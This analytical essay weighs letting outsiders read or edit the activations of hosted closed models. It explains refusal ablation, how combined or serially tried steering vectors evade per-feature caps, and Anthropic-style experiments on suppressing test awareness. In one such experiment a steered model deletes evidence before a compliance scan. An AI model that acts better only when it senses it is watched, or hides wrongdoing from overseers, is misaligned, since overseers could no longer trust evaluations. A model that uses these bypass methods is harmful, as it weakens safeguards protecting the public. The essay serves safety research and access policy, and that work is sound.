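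The test was fairly generous to open-weight models. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark scores to allow for uncertainty, and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months. Even six months may understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and some closed models have too few public results to appear in the index.

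The more recent *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found a shorter lag for the best open-weight model. As of 3 December, that model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so published estimates differ partly because they were made at different times. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

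Open-weight models seem to lag further behind leading closed models in hacking than in general ability. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and estimated the lag at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the network result less weight because it comes from fewer tests.

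AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so its July figures suggested that open-weight models were catching up. It is unclear whether this has continued. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a lag of six to seven months in October on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). However, AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores are based on only a few results.

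The difference is smaller still on some practical tasks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the evaluation company Vals tested models on two simulated corporate break-ins. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only through a restricted programme, achieved about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%. An attempt cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with the OpenAI model. In another test, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws researchers had planted in web applications and outperformed five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. A small security firm ran that test and used only medium-sized applications, so the result is weak evidence about the hardest attacks.

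The argument that a hosted interface adds little risk is strong for many kinds of misuse. A fraudster who wants a convincing scam email gains almost nothing from a slightly better model, and using a hosted one would mean passing any checks the host makes and leaving a record of the request. Downloading an open-weight model is easier and gives no developer a record of the request.

### The case that the added risk is large

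The same few months can matter a great deal if a model gains a dangerous ability during them, and such a change can be abrupt. AISI built a simulated network called Zero Energy with strong defences and no planted route through them, then told models to gain control of the network's research systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, at median costs of $429 and $168 respectively.

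AISI had disabled the models' safeguards for this test, so it shows roughly what someone might gain by removing them. It does not show that they could break into a real company, because the network had no human defenders, some Windows protections were off, and a faulty router setting made the start easier than AISI had intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Still, models one generation behind failed the task completely, a difference that an average lag in months does not convey.

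OpenAI reached a similar view of Astra's abilities. *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. No earlier OpenAI model had received this designation. A model meets the threshold if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

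According to OpenAI's launch announcement, the public version of Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI offers a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to selected customers. If outsiders could ablate refusal in Astra, they might recover abilities that OpenAI had withheld from the public. They could not get the same help by editing the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, which was well behind Astra on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October (160 to 171).

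It is unknown how much of that ability users could recover through ablation, partly because some of Astra's restrictions may depend on filters outside the model. Hosting Astra would still be riskier than hosting a model that could not carry out such attacks at all, because H is much greater for Astra.

Timing also matters. AISI regards the lag before open-weight models catch up as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get comparable models without safeguards. An interface that let attackers misuse a new model in its first month would use up most of that time. The prospect of open-weight models catching up in half a year is therefore little reassurance, since the harm would come before they did. If the host always offered its newest model, each release would recreate the problem.

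The harm might also spread beyond the people who use the interface. Charnock and colleagues warn that outside evaluators with deep access could learn how to bypass a model's safeguards, and that attackers could use this knowledge if it leaked. In an extreme case, a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack. They think developers can probably manage these risks with technical and legal safeguards. But if a leaked method worked on the public product, the people able to misuse the model would grow from a small group of researchers to anyone who could prompt it.

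### How the answer depends on the hosted model

Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different models. Letting users ablate refusal could add almost no risk on one model and a serious risk on another.

Hosting an old closed model adds little risk once open-weight models have overtaken it. In cybersecurity, for example, GPT-5.4 scores slightly lower on Epoch AI's index than GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. The two scores are close and uncertain, so a cautious host might wait for a wider margin. The host should also compare the models separately on each dangerous subject. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cybersecurity results, and a closed model that no longer leads in hacking might still be unusually good at biology. This strength could be missed in a general index, which averages the subjects.

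Hosting a current open-weight model adds even less risk, because users could make the same edits to their own copies. The largest models need expensive hardware, so a free service might help someone who could not afford to run one. But that person could rent computing power or look for a copy that someone else had stripped of its safeguards. An attacker with these options would be unlikely to choose an interface that identified its users.

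The risk added by a hosted interface to a current closed model depends on what the user wants to do. In the easier of Vals' two simulated break-ins, DeepSeek did about as well as OpenAI's restricted model. In the harder one, which required breaking into one company to reach another, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek 21. An interface to the OpenAI model would therefore add more risk for long, difficult attacks than for simple ones. A model like Astra could outperform open-weight models by an even larger margin. Testing open-weight models on Zero Energy, a task on which Astra succeeds and its predecessor fails, would give a better idea of how much larger.

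A hosted interface adds the most risk when it runs an unreleased model, partly because nobody outside the developer can otherwise prompt or fine-tune that model. Without the interface, attackers would have to use weaker models. Published estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones also understate the gap to an unreleased model, because they measure from the best publicly available closed model. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

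A developer may not yet know what its unreleased model can do. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it concluded that the model was. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's development until it had suitable safeguards. If OpenAI had let outsiders edit Astra's activations in July, it would have done so before it understood the risk.

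OpenAI also began monitoring its own use of Astra more closely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a system that checks the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to bypass safeguards. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and after 7 August OpenAI required it whenever Astra used tools. Giving outsiders write access to such a model with weaker monitoring than the developer applies to its own staff would make little sense. The added risk is smaller for evaluators who already have a version of the same model with reduced safeguards, since they gain less by ablating its refusal.

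## What researchers lose without permission to edit activations

A read-only research interface would avoid most of the risk described so far. Researchers could still look for directions, train activation probes and compare models, but they could not test whether a direction they found affects what the model does.

### Testing for a cause

A direction can correlate with a behaviour without causing it. Both may depend on something else in the text, or the direction may only record what the model has already written.

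Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's activations that has high readings when the subject of a sentence is plural. The reading predicts whether the model writes "is" or "are" next in 97% of sentences, so the researcher hypothesizes that the model uses this direction to choose the verb. However, most English plurals end in "s", so the direction might track spelling while the model picks the verb some other way. Sentences about "children" or "mice" would rule out spelling, but the direction could still track another property that plural subjects share.

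The researcher ablates the direction while the model processes openings such as "The keys to the cabinet". If the model produces "are" 96% of the time before the edit and 55% of the time after it, the model might rely on the direction, or any edit of this size might disrupt it. As a control, the researcher removes an equally large component along an unrelated direction. If the model still produces "are" 95% of the time, the result favours the hypothesis that it relies on the original direction. The evidence is stronger if adding that direction to a sentence about one key also makes the model produce "are".

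If the rate had stayed at 96% after ablation, the model would not have needed the direction to make this choice. This negative result would be weaker evidence, because the model may carry the same information along a second direction. The activations before the edit would have been the same in either case, so observing them could not have shown whether the model needed the direction.

Researchers can also copy part of the activations from one run into another, an edit that Bucknall and Trager call path patching. For example, a researcher could copy activations from a sentence about several keys into a sentence about one key, then see whether the verb becomes plural.

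### Why auditors want deeper access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that an auditor with black-box access can prove a failure exists by finding a prompt that causes it, but can't test enough prompts to prove there are no failures, because the number of possible inputs is far too large. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, since models' explanations often differ from the reasoning behind their answers. Later proposals for auditing AI models build on this argument.

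One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views. With black-box access, an auditor who wants to show that a model ignores a user's politics can only collect answers and look for bias. With access to activations, the auditor could train a classifier on them to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If the classifier failed, that would be better evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics.

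This test needs only read access, but a successful classifier would show only that the information is there. The auditor would have to edit the activations to learn whether the model acts on it. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to be able to run latent-space attacks, in which a tester changes activations directly instead of searching for a prompt with the same effect. They expect this to make some faults easier to find, including deception and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off).

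*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that it carries less risk and produces results that match how the system behaves in practice. Editing lacks this last advantage because an edited model may be in a state that no prompt would produce, so its behaviour does not directly predict what ordinary users will see. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more than black-box access.

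In a 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with deeper access to a model miss fewer dangerous abilities. They define three levels of access and match them to the wording of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The highest level includes white-box access, and they suggest it for models with a sudden jump in ability and for cases where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. Write access also adds the most risk for these models.

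Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much confidence they provide, on a scale from 1 to 4. They expect greater confidence will probably require access to a model's weights or activations, or the ability to modify the model, such as by fine-tuning it. However, they reserve full white-box access for levels 3 and 4, which they consider beyond current technical and organisational means. They recommend level 1 now for frontier developers generally, and level 2 soon for the most advanced. So neither paper makes activation editing a routine part of audits today. The two papers' agreement with Casper and colleagues is also less independent than it looks, because Stephen Casper is an author of all three.

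### What researchers have used

Bucknall and Trager's literature review recorded how the researchers behind each of its 66 safety papers got access to the models they studied.

| How researchers got access | Interpretability | Alignment | Evaluation | Robustness | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house model | 14 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 32 |
| Open-source model | 9 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 22 |
| Public API | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
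| More than one of these | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone. The researchers used either a model their own organisation had built or one with public weights. They also inspected and modified model internals more often than researchers in other areas, and they used activations slightly more than other internal features.

Company researchers used in-house models far more often than academics did, in 26 of their 37 papers compared with 1 of 18. The sample probably overstates how common in-house models were, because Bucknall and Trager started from the publications of five AI companies and then added papers that cited those publications.

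The interviews give some idea of the projects that nobody started, which a count of published papers misses. Seven of the 12 interviewees, all of them academics, said access largely determined which projects they took on. One said their laboratory had chosen other projects to avoid the limits. Another wanted to study how a model keeps track of words after a user has replaced them with x and y. Large closed models did this easily, but the open ones struggled, so it made little sense to look for the mechanism in them.

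In the literature, which dates from April 2023, interviewees said that a lack of large models was not yet holding interpretability back, because most of its methods worked only on very small ones. Their view would be very different now, as Anthropic has since used interpretability methods on its most capable models before release.

### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which describes the model and its safety tests, reports an attempt to measure this by steering. There was reason for concern because, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic had found that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training.

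The main experiment used 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong. In one, an AI assistant had been leaking its company's techniques to students and had a chance to delete the evidence before a compliance scan. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it did not misbehave in any of the scenarios.

The researchers then steered the model away from directions associated with being tested. Some were features from a sparse autoencoder, and others were vectors made by contrasting tests with real situations. Steering away from each one made the model mention testing significantly less often. Steering away from some also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, though most of the vectors gave rates of 1–5% or zero. In the leak scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete the files, but the steered one did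 its routine work and then deleted them.

As a control, the researchers steered with ten random features, which reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misbehaviour. This control was important because Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors can weaken refusal too. It did not match every vector perfectly, because the random features were the same length as the test-related features, while the contrast vectors varied in length.

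Steering raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research. Misbehaviour stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime, where the unsteered model mentioned testing only 10% of the time. The older Claude Sonnet 4, without any steering, misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 main scenarios and more than 40% of the sabotage scenarios.

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests, but that the model had also improved in other ways. The results fit that conclusion, although the steering may have done more than suppress test awareness. A vector could combine awareness of tests with ethical concepts, which Anthropic thinks unlikely but cannot rule out. The steered model also deleted the files without discussing the decision, which was unusual even for a misbehaving model, so the edit may have damaged its reasoning.

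Anthropic also collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 without editing its activations, and found that readings of the test-related features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. The readings were somewhat better at showing whether the model had mentioned a test, but they covered the text of the response, so the features might have been responding to a remark the model had already made. With read access alone, researchers would have had much weaker evidence that test awareness affects behaviour.

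Anthropic has repeated the steering on later models. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing test awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour in that model. In Claude Mythos Preview, the steering increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking, according to hugobowne's summary *Evaluation Awareness*. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6. In Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found a slightly larger effect on deception than in earlier models, but still called it modest.

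The question is becoming more pressing because mentions of being tested are significantly more common in Claude Sonnet 5's output than in that of earlier models. Anthropic reports that the model's activations appear to largely separate tests from real use, though the company has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

No outsider could repeat these experiments with the access Anthropic gives the public. Anyone can write similar scenarios and count how often Claude misbehaves, but suppressing test awareness requires write access to the model's activations. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, knew of no closed model whose provider lets outsiders even read its internal states. Outside evaluators with special access may not be much better placed. Charnock and colleagues report that such evaluators often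 get only black-box access, and that two organisations that tested Sonnet 4.5 before its release had less than a week. Evaluators embedded in the company might be able to run the experiments.

For now, readers have to trust results reported by a company that benefits when they are reassuring. Anthropic itself recommends making white-box audits a standard part of safety testing before release.

### Testing how easily refusal fails

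A host might allow edits in general but forbid any that affect safety. That rule would have blocked Anthropic's experiment, which tested whether a model would behave worse. In a related experiment with longer conversations, the steered model misbehaved mostly by following harmful instructions. A host watching the outputs could mistake this for an attempt to remove refusal.

The rule would also prevent researchers from measuring how robust refusal is. If a developer claims to have trained a model whose refusal survives ablation, the obvious check is to ablate refusal and count how often the model complies. Arditi, Korznikov and their colleagues ran tests of this kind on open-weight models. Korznikov and colleagues also showed that features for grammar or lists can weaken refusal. A host that forbade such tests on its own model would have to guess whether the same is true of that model.

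Brundage and colleagues explain that a helpful-only model, which has no safeguards, helps auditors estimate how much harm a system could do if its safeguards failed. It is no substitute for editing activations, though, because auditors can't use a model without refusals to test how easily safeguards fail.

Casper and colleagues also argue for testing models by editing their activations, because a prompt can change behaviour only by changing activations. If no modest edit defeats refusal, a prompt is less likely to. Passing such a test would therefore be stronger evidence of safety than resisting a list of known jailbreaks. However, the evidence that resistance to one kind of attack implies resistance to the other comes from image models and may not apply to language models.

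If a model stops refusing when its activations are edited, the result is harder to interpret than if it keeps refusing. A strong enough edit will probably break any model's refusal, and it may do so in a way that no prompt could. A useful result would therefore include the size of the edit, the effect of random edits of the same size, and whether the model could still do ordinary tasks. The result would matter most to a developer that steers its own product or worries that someone might steal the weights, since in those cases the model may run with edited activations.

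### Open-weight models as substitutes

Researchers can do much of this work without a closed model. The experiment with "is" and "are" needs only a model that writes grammatical English, and all the studies of weakened refusal described earlier used public weights.

Michaelov and colleagues recommend using an open-weight model whenever possible, because researchers can download a copy that stays the same. If a company changes or withdraws a closed model, nobody can repeat the experiment. Closed products also add hidden instructions and filters to the model, so researchers may not know which part of the system caused a result. Michaelov and colleagues rate closed models as insufficient for research on internal mechanisms. They rate open-weight models as sometimes sufficient, because some questions also require the training data or code.

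This criticism applies to closed models as companies offer them now, where users send text and get text back. A research interface that exposed the activations of a fixed version, and let researchers separate the model from its filters, would address much of it. But open-weight models already have these advantages, and researchers can study their internals for free through hosted services in the United States and Europe.

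Open-weight models have also become much better substitutes. The academics Bucknall and Trager interviewed wanted to study abilities that the open models of 2023 lacked. The best open-weight models now trail closed ones by months, which leaves far fewer abilities exclusive to closed models.

Researchers can even train a substitute model to study a particular question. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project at MATS, a research training programme, that trained models to act differently when someone was evaluating them. Because the researchers know what behaviour they trained, they can check whether suppressing test awareness reveals it. Such models are better than Claude for testing the method, since nobody knows the right answer for Claude in advance.

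Experiments on open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen cannot show how Claude behaves, and the effect of steering can change even within one model's training. When Anthropic ran its experiment on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, steering raised misbehaviour by more than it did in the final version, in some cases above the rate for Sonnet 4. If two versions of the same model differ this much, results from those models are weak evidence about whether a new Claude model behaves well only because it recognises tests.

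The same is true of other questions about a particular product. How well a model's refusal withstands edits depends on its training, and developers may train refusal very differently. Even Michaelov and colleagues accept that researchers who study harm from systems in public use should study those systems. When an ability appears first in a closed model, researchers also have no open-weight substitute until another developer matches it.

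For these questions, a ban on outside editing hinders independent checking more than discovery, because the developer can run the experiments itself. Developers could restore some of that checking by letting outsiders edit older closed models. For example, Anthropic could let them repeat its experiment on Sonnet 4.5 to see whether the published results hold up. This would add little risk if open-weight models had overtaken Sonnet 4.5 in every dangerous subject. But outsiders would learn little about the newest model, and a result that arrives a year after a model's release comes too late to affect the decision to release it.

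## Choosing which operations to offer

From narrowest to widest access, a host could let users read summaries of activations, read the activations themselves, steer features from an approved catalogue, add their own vectors, ablate directions they choose, or submit programs that edit the model in almost any way. Each step allows new experiments and gives users more ways to weaken the model's refusals.

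### An expert ranking of the risks

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rated the security risks of each kind of access that an outside evaluator might have to a closed model. They wrote for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, and drew on three workshops with evaluators, security specialists and developers' staff in late 2025. They call the result the Access–Risk Matrix. These are its ratings for the three kinds of access that matter most to a research interface:

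| Risk | Ordinary querying | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to rebuild it | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Manipulation of the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Jailbreak or other safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Use for real-world harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
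| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts its permission | Medium | Not rated | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider changing a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall because it has four high ratings, while no other kind in the full matrix has more than two. They place ordinary querying among the least risky, but both kinds of access are rated high for safety bypass.

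The risks from querying and from write access are not necessarily equal. Hurel and colleagues give a high rating when a kind of access is a primary means of attack and the attack would be much harder without it. Ordinary querying qualifies because jailbreaks are prompts, which nobody can send without access to the model. A host needs to know how much risk it adds by giving write access to people who can already send prompts. Their three-level scale cannot show this because querying already has the highest rating.

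The category for changing internals is also broad, covering temporary edits to activations, fine-tuning, direct changes to weights and changes to safety controls. The sources cited for its ratings all concern lasting changes, such as hidden backdoors or fine-tuning that undoes safety training. Hurel and colleagues define model manipulation as a persistent change that affects everyone who uses the model afterwards. Steering ends with the request and affects no other user, so it is closer to their definition of a jailbreak, which leaves the model unchanged. The high rating for manipulation is therefore weak evidence about the risk of an interface that offers only temporary edits. The high rating for safety bypass does fit such an interface, but the best evidence for it comes from experiments like Arditi and colleagues', not from the sources cited in the matrix.

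Google, which supported the project, has a commercial interest in how risky outside access to closed models appears. The ratings don't obviously favour developers, since Hurel and colleagues argue for more outside evaluation with better security. They call the ratings "merely indicative" and expect others to revise them. The matrix is most useful as a checklist. It gives write access a single row, and a host needs a finer division to choose between particular edits.

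### Reading summaries and raw activations

A summary could be a list of the features active in a text, the score from an activation probe, or the average reading along a direction over a whole dataset. Even a few numbers can support useful research. In December 2024, Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, launched Ember, a hosted service for reading and steering features in two open-weight Llama models. In one demonstration, Goodfire classified the sentiment of financial texts with a short series of yes-or-no tests on three features: "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". The tests were right 75% of the time, and repeating the work would require only three readings per text.

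Summaries of activations can't change what the model writes, but they could help a user improve a jailbreak. Suppose an interface returns a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the activations indicate a harmful request. A user whose reworded prompt is still refused might see that the score fell from 0.92 to 0.81, which the refusal alone wouldn't show, and keep rewording in the same way until the model complies.

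The host could withhold readings of features related to harm and refusal, round the scores, or return only averages over many texts. Averages make it harder to tell which wording helped. These limits would mostly affect people who study refusal, who may need the withheld readings.

Raw activations let researchers look for things the host has not labelled. They can train their own probes, or find concepts that are not represented along a straight line, such as the days of the week, which form a circle. A catalogue of features contains only what one interpretability tool found, so researchers need the raw activations to find what the tool missed.

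Withholding a refusal feature from the catalogue gives little protection if users can read raw activations, because they can search for related patterns. Finding such a pattern doesn't change the model's behavior unless the user can also modify activations, which fits Hurel and colleagues' medium rating for the safety-bypass risk of reading internals. They consider theft and accidental exposure more serious risks of read access, but their high rating for theft refers to copying the weights, and an interface can return activations without exposing weights.

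A host can limit how much raw activation data each user reads. In a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation, a text of 1,000 tokens produces about 655 million numbers. A researcher training a probe may need only the last token's activation at one layer, which is 8,192 numbers, or one 80,000th of the total. Most researchers could probably start with a few layers and a modest quota, and ask for more if an experiment required it.

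### Steering from an approved catalogue

A catalogue lets users change the model's behaviour only with vectors that the host chose in advance. They pick a feature, set a strength and compare the output with an unsteered run, which is enough to test whether many labelled concepts affect behaviour. For example, outsiders could repeat part of Anthropic's experiment on test awareness if the catalogue included the same features.

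In 2024, Anthropic offered something like this for a closed model when it invited developers to apply for its Beta Steering API, which let them steer a subset of Claude's internal features. Applicants had to explain who they were and what they planned to do, and Anthropic warned that it could not admit everyone. Applicants agreed not to use steering in products, and not to attempt to use it to cause harm or "bypass Claude's ethical training". Anthropic could monitor what they did and end their access at any time, for any reason.

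The agreement gave Anthropic clear grounds for removing someone who misused the service. However, it covered only deliberate attempts to weaken refusal, so a developer who did so by accident would not have broken it. It also seems to have ruled out research on how easily refusal fails, since measuring that requires trying to make it fail.

Goodfire relied more on technical restrictions for Ember. Before launch, it removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and it filtered the user's input and the model's output. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features, and Goodfire assessed each request. This exception was important because safety researchers often want to study those features.

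Users could find the remaining features by searching for a concept or comparing examples. They could also describe the behaviour they wanted and let a function called Auto Steer select the features and adjust their weights. Auto Steer makes steering easier for beginners, but it also lets users apply a combination of features without examining any of them.

Steering can also strengthen refusal. In another demonstration, Goodfire turned up the model's refusal feature when it detected signs of a jailbreak, which Goodfire says made the model much more resistant. A host that wants to allow such experiments could accept only positive strengths for that feature, so that users could study what happens when a model refuses too much but could not turn the feature down.

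It is unclear whether either service still runs in its original form. The Beta Steering API has probably closed. Claude Help Center's *Available beta and research preview features* (2026), dated 23 April, lists nine features, none involving steering. The list may be incomplete, but Michaelov and colleagues also knew of no closed model in 2026 whose provider let outsiders read its internal states. Anthropic's published 2024 steering experiments used Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic retired on 21 July 2025, according to the website AI Tools History Archive. If the API used that model, it would have needed a new one by then, but the application form doesn't specify which Claude model it used.

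Ember changed more gradually. In April 2025, Goodfire said it had grown into a general platform for many kinds of models. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* now promotes Silico, which helps teams understand and debug their own models. Customers have to request access. Goodfire may have absorbed its original service for steering Llama into later products or discontinued it.

### Why a label cannot certify an edit

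Removing features with dangerous labels protects against the most obvious misuse, such as turning up a feature for malicious code. It protects less well against steering that weakens the model's refusals, because a label describes the texts in which a feature is active, and turning the feature up may have a different effect.

In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model, with 29 features related to social bias and political views, then gave it multiple-choice tests. A feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" raised the model's gender bias score by 10% between the lowest and highest strengths in the main range. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, although the feature is not necessarily active in texts about age. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with a 3.9%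 change from a feature about immigration.

These tests measured bias and knowledge, and did not include harmful requests. The evidence about refusal comes from open-weight models. Li, Xiong and their colleagues found that vectors made for harmless purposes can make attacks on these models succeed more often, and Korznikov and colleagues found that features for grammar and lists can too. There is no obvious reason that a filter like Ember's, which removes features associated with harm, would remove grammar or list features.

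In preliminary experiments, Anthropic found that changing the prompt affected unrelated answers about as much as steering did. Unpredictable side effects alone are therefore not a good reason for a host that allows arbitrary prompts to reject steering. The host has a stronger reason for caution if the model's developers trained it to keep refusing harmful requests under unusual prompts but never tested whether it still refuses when its activations are edited.

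### Testing each vector before release

A host could test how each vector affects refusal instead of relying on its label. It would send the model a set of harmful requests with and without the vector, count how many the model answers in each case, and publish the vector only if the increase is below some threshold, though that threshold is hard to set.

Suppose the host tests a vector on 100 requests and the model refuses them all. If the vector's true attack success rate is p, the chance of this result is

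(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

For p = 3%, a vector that makes the model answer 3 in every 100 harmful requests would have about a 5% chance of passing the test. With 300 requests, a vector with a 1% rate would have about the same chance. Both figures assume that the test requests resemble the ones an attacker would send, which is doubtful because a feature may work only in some categories of harm.

Rejecting every feature that led to even one harmful answer would also leave few in the catalogue. Only 183 of the 1,000 features that Korznikov and colleagues tested would remain, and some of those would presumably fail on other requests. More robust models might lose fewer features, but nobody has published comparable figures for the newest closed models.

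A better rule might depend on the subject of the request. The host could tolerate a few generic scam emails, which add little risk, but reject a vector after a single useful answer about biological weapons. This would keep more vectors in the catalogue and concentrate testing on subjects in which the hosted model knows more than the alternatives. The host would need specialists to help write the test requests on those subjects and judge the answers.

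The test should also include jailbreaks, because Li and colleagues found much larger effects when they combined steering with a simple jailbreak template. It should cover several strengths, because a very strong push can leave the model too incoherent to give harmful answers, and a vector that passes at maximum strength could still be dangerous at a lower one. Positive and negative strengths need separate tests.

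For 1,000 features, 100 requests, five strengths and both signs, the host would have to generate and judge a million answers:

1,000 × 100 × 5 × 2 = 1,000,000

A developer that serves a popular model could probably afford this testing, since it already generates text on a far larger scale. But Anthropic took only ten samples for each question in its test of 29 features, and considered more samples too expensive. A university running a shared interface would have less money. The host would also need to repeat the tests after each model update, because the same steering can have a different effect on a new version.

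### Limits on strength and combinations

A cap on steering strength is easy to enforce, but a host could set it by the wrong measure, such as the model's accuracy rather than its safety. Anthropic tested strengths from −20 to 20 and found that Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on general knowledge questions was highest between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The same range worked for all 29 features. It would be a natural cap for a product because users could see the effects of steering without ruining the model.

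The range of steering that preserves the model's general ability is less suitable as a safety limit. Someone who wants harmful help also needs the model to remain capable. Steering can weaken refusal while barely affecting general ability, so a cap based on general ability mainly blocks edits that would have produced nonsense.

The host could instead set each vector's cap from the refusal test. Suppose a vector leads the model to answer 0% of harmful requests at strength 1, 1% at strength 2 and 6% at strength 3. A host that tolerates 1% would cap that vector at strength 2. For some vectors, the cap may be too low to show the effect a researcher wants to study, and the researcher would then have to apply for an exception or use an open-weight model.

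Caps on single features do not control what happens when a user combines them. Steering with two vectors is the same as steering with their sum:

h' = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

In the earlier two-number example, the refusal direction was r = (1, 0) and the activation was h = (3, 4). Let v₁ = (−0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (−0.6, −0.8), each with length one. Adding either vector at strength 1 lowers the refusal reading from 3 to 2.4 and changes the second entry. Adding both gives (1.8, 4), so the refusal reading falls twice as far and the changes to the second entry cancel out.

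Capping the combined length helps but doesn't solve the problem. The sum of v₁ and v₂ is (−1.2, 0), which becomes (−1, 0) when scaled down to length one. This vector lowers the refusal reading by 1, whereas v₁ or v₂ alone lowers it by only 0.6. Each original vector overlaps only partly with refusal, but the combined one does nothing except reduce it. Real refusal is more complicated than a single direction, but Korznikov and colleagues showed that weak vectors can combine into a much more effective one.

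Testing every combination of features is impractical. A catalogue of 1,000 features contains 499,500 pairs, and sending 100 requests for each pair at a single strength would produce about 50 million answers to check. The simplest limit is to allow one feature per run. The host could then allow particular combinations after testing them, for example when a researcher wants to know how two concepts interact.

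A one-feature limit still lets users try features one after another. If each feature independently had a 4.6% chance of working on a given request, the average Korznikov and colleagues found for Llama-3.1 8B, then at least one of ten features would work 38% of the time, and at least one of 50 would work about 90% of the time. The chances are not independent and differ greatly between requests, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly small chances add up over repeated attempts. The host should therefore limit how many features a user can apply to the same request or close variants of it.

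### Adding a user's own vector

Many experiments need a vector that no catalogue contains. A researcher may have derived the vector with a new method, or may need it to test a competing account of what a feature represents. For example, outsiders with access only to a catalogue could not have made their own version of the contrast vectors in Anthropic's work on test awareness. Researchers also need random vectors as controls, although the host could generate those and match their length to the vector under study.

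Letting users supply their own vectors also gives them a fairly direct way to bypass safety measures. Such a vector could steer the model away from refusal, reproduce the effects of bad training, or combine many weaker vectors. The one-feature limit can't prevent that last case, because the user adds the vectors beforehand and submits only the result.

At minimum, the host would need to cap the length of αv rather than α alone, because a user could otherwise get round a cap of 2 on α by submitting a vector ten times as long. The host could also remove the part of the vector that overlaps with known refusal directions, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that this would be a weak defence by itself. Removing part of the vector also changes the experiment, so the researcher would have to know how much was removed to interpret the result.

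The host could catch more of the dangerous vectors by automatically testing each new one on a set of harmful requests before letting the user try it, as it would for vectors in the catalogue. This would add a delay and some cost to every experiment, but many research projects could tolerate a few minutes' wait.

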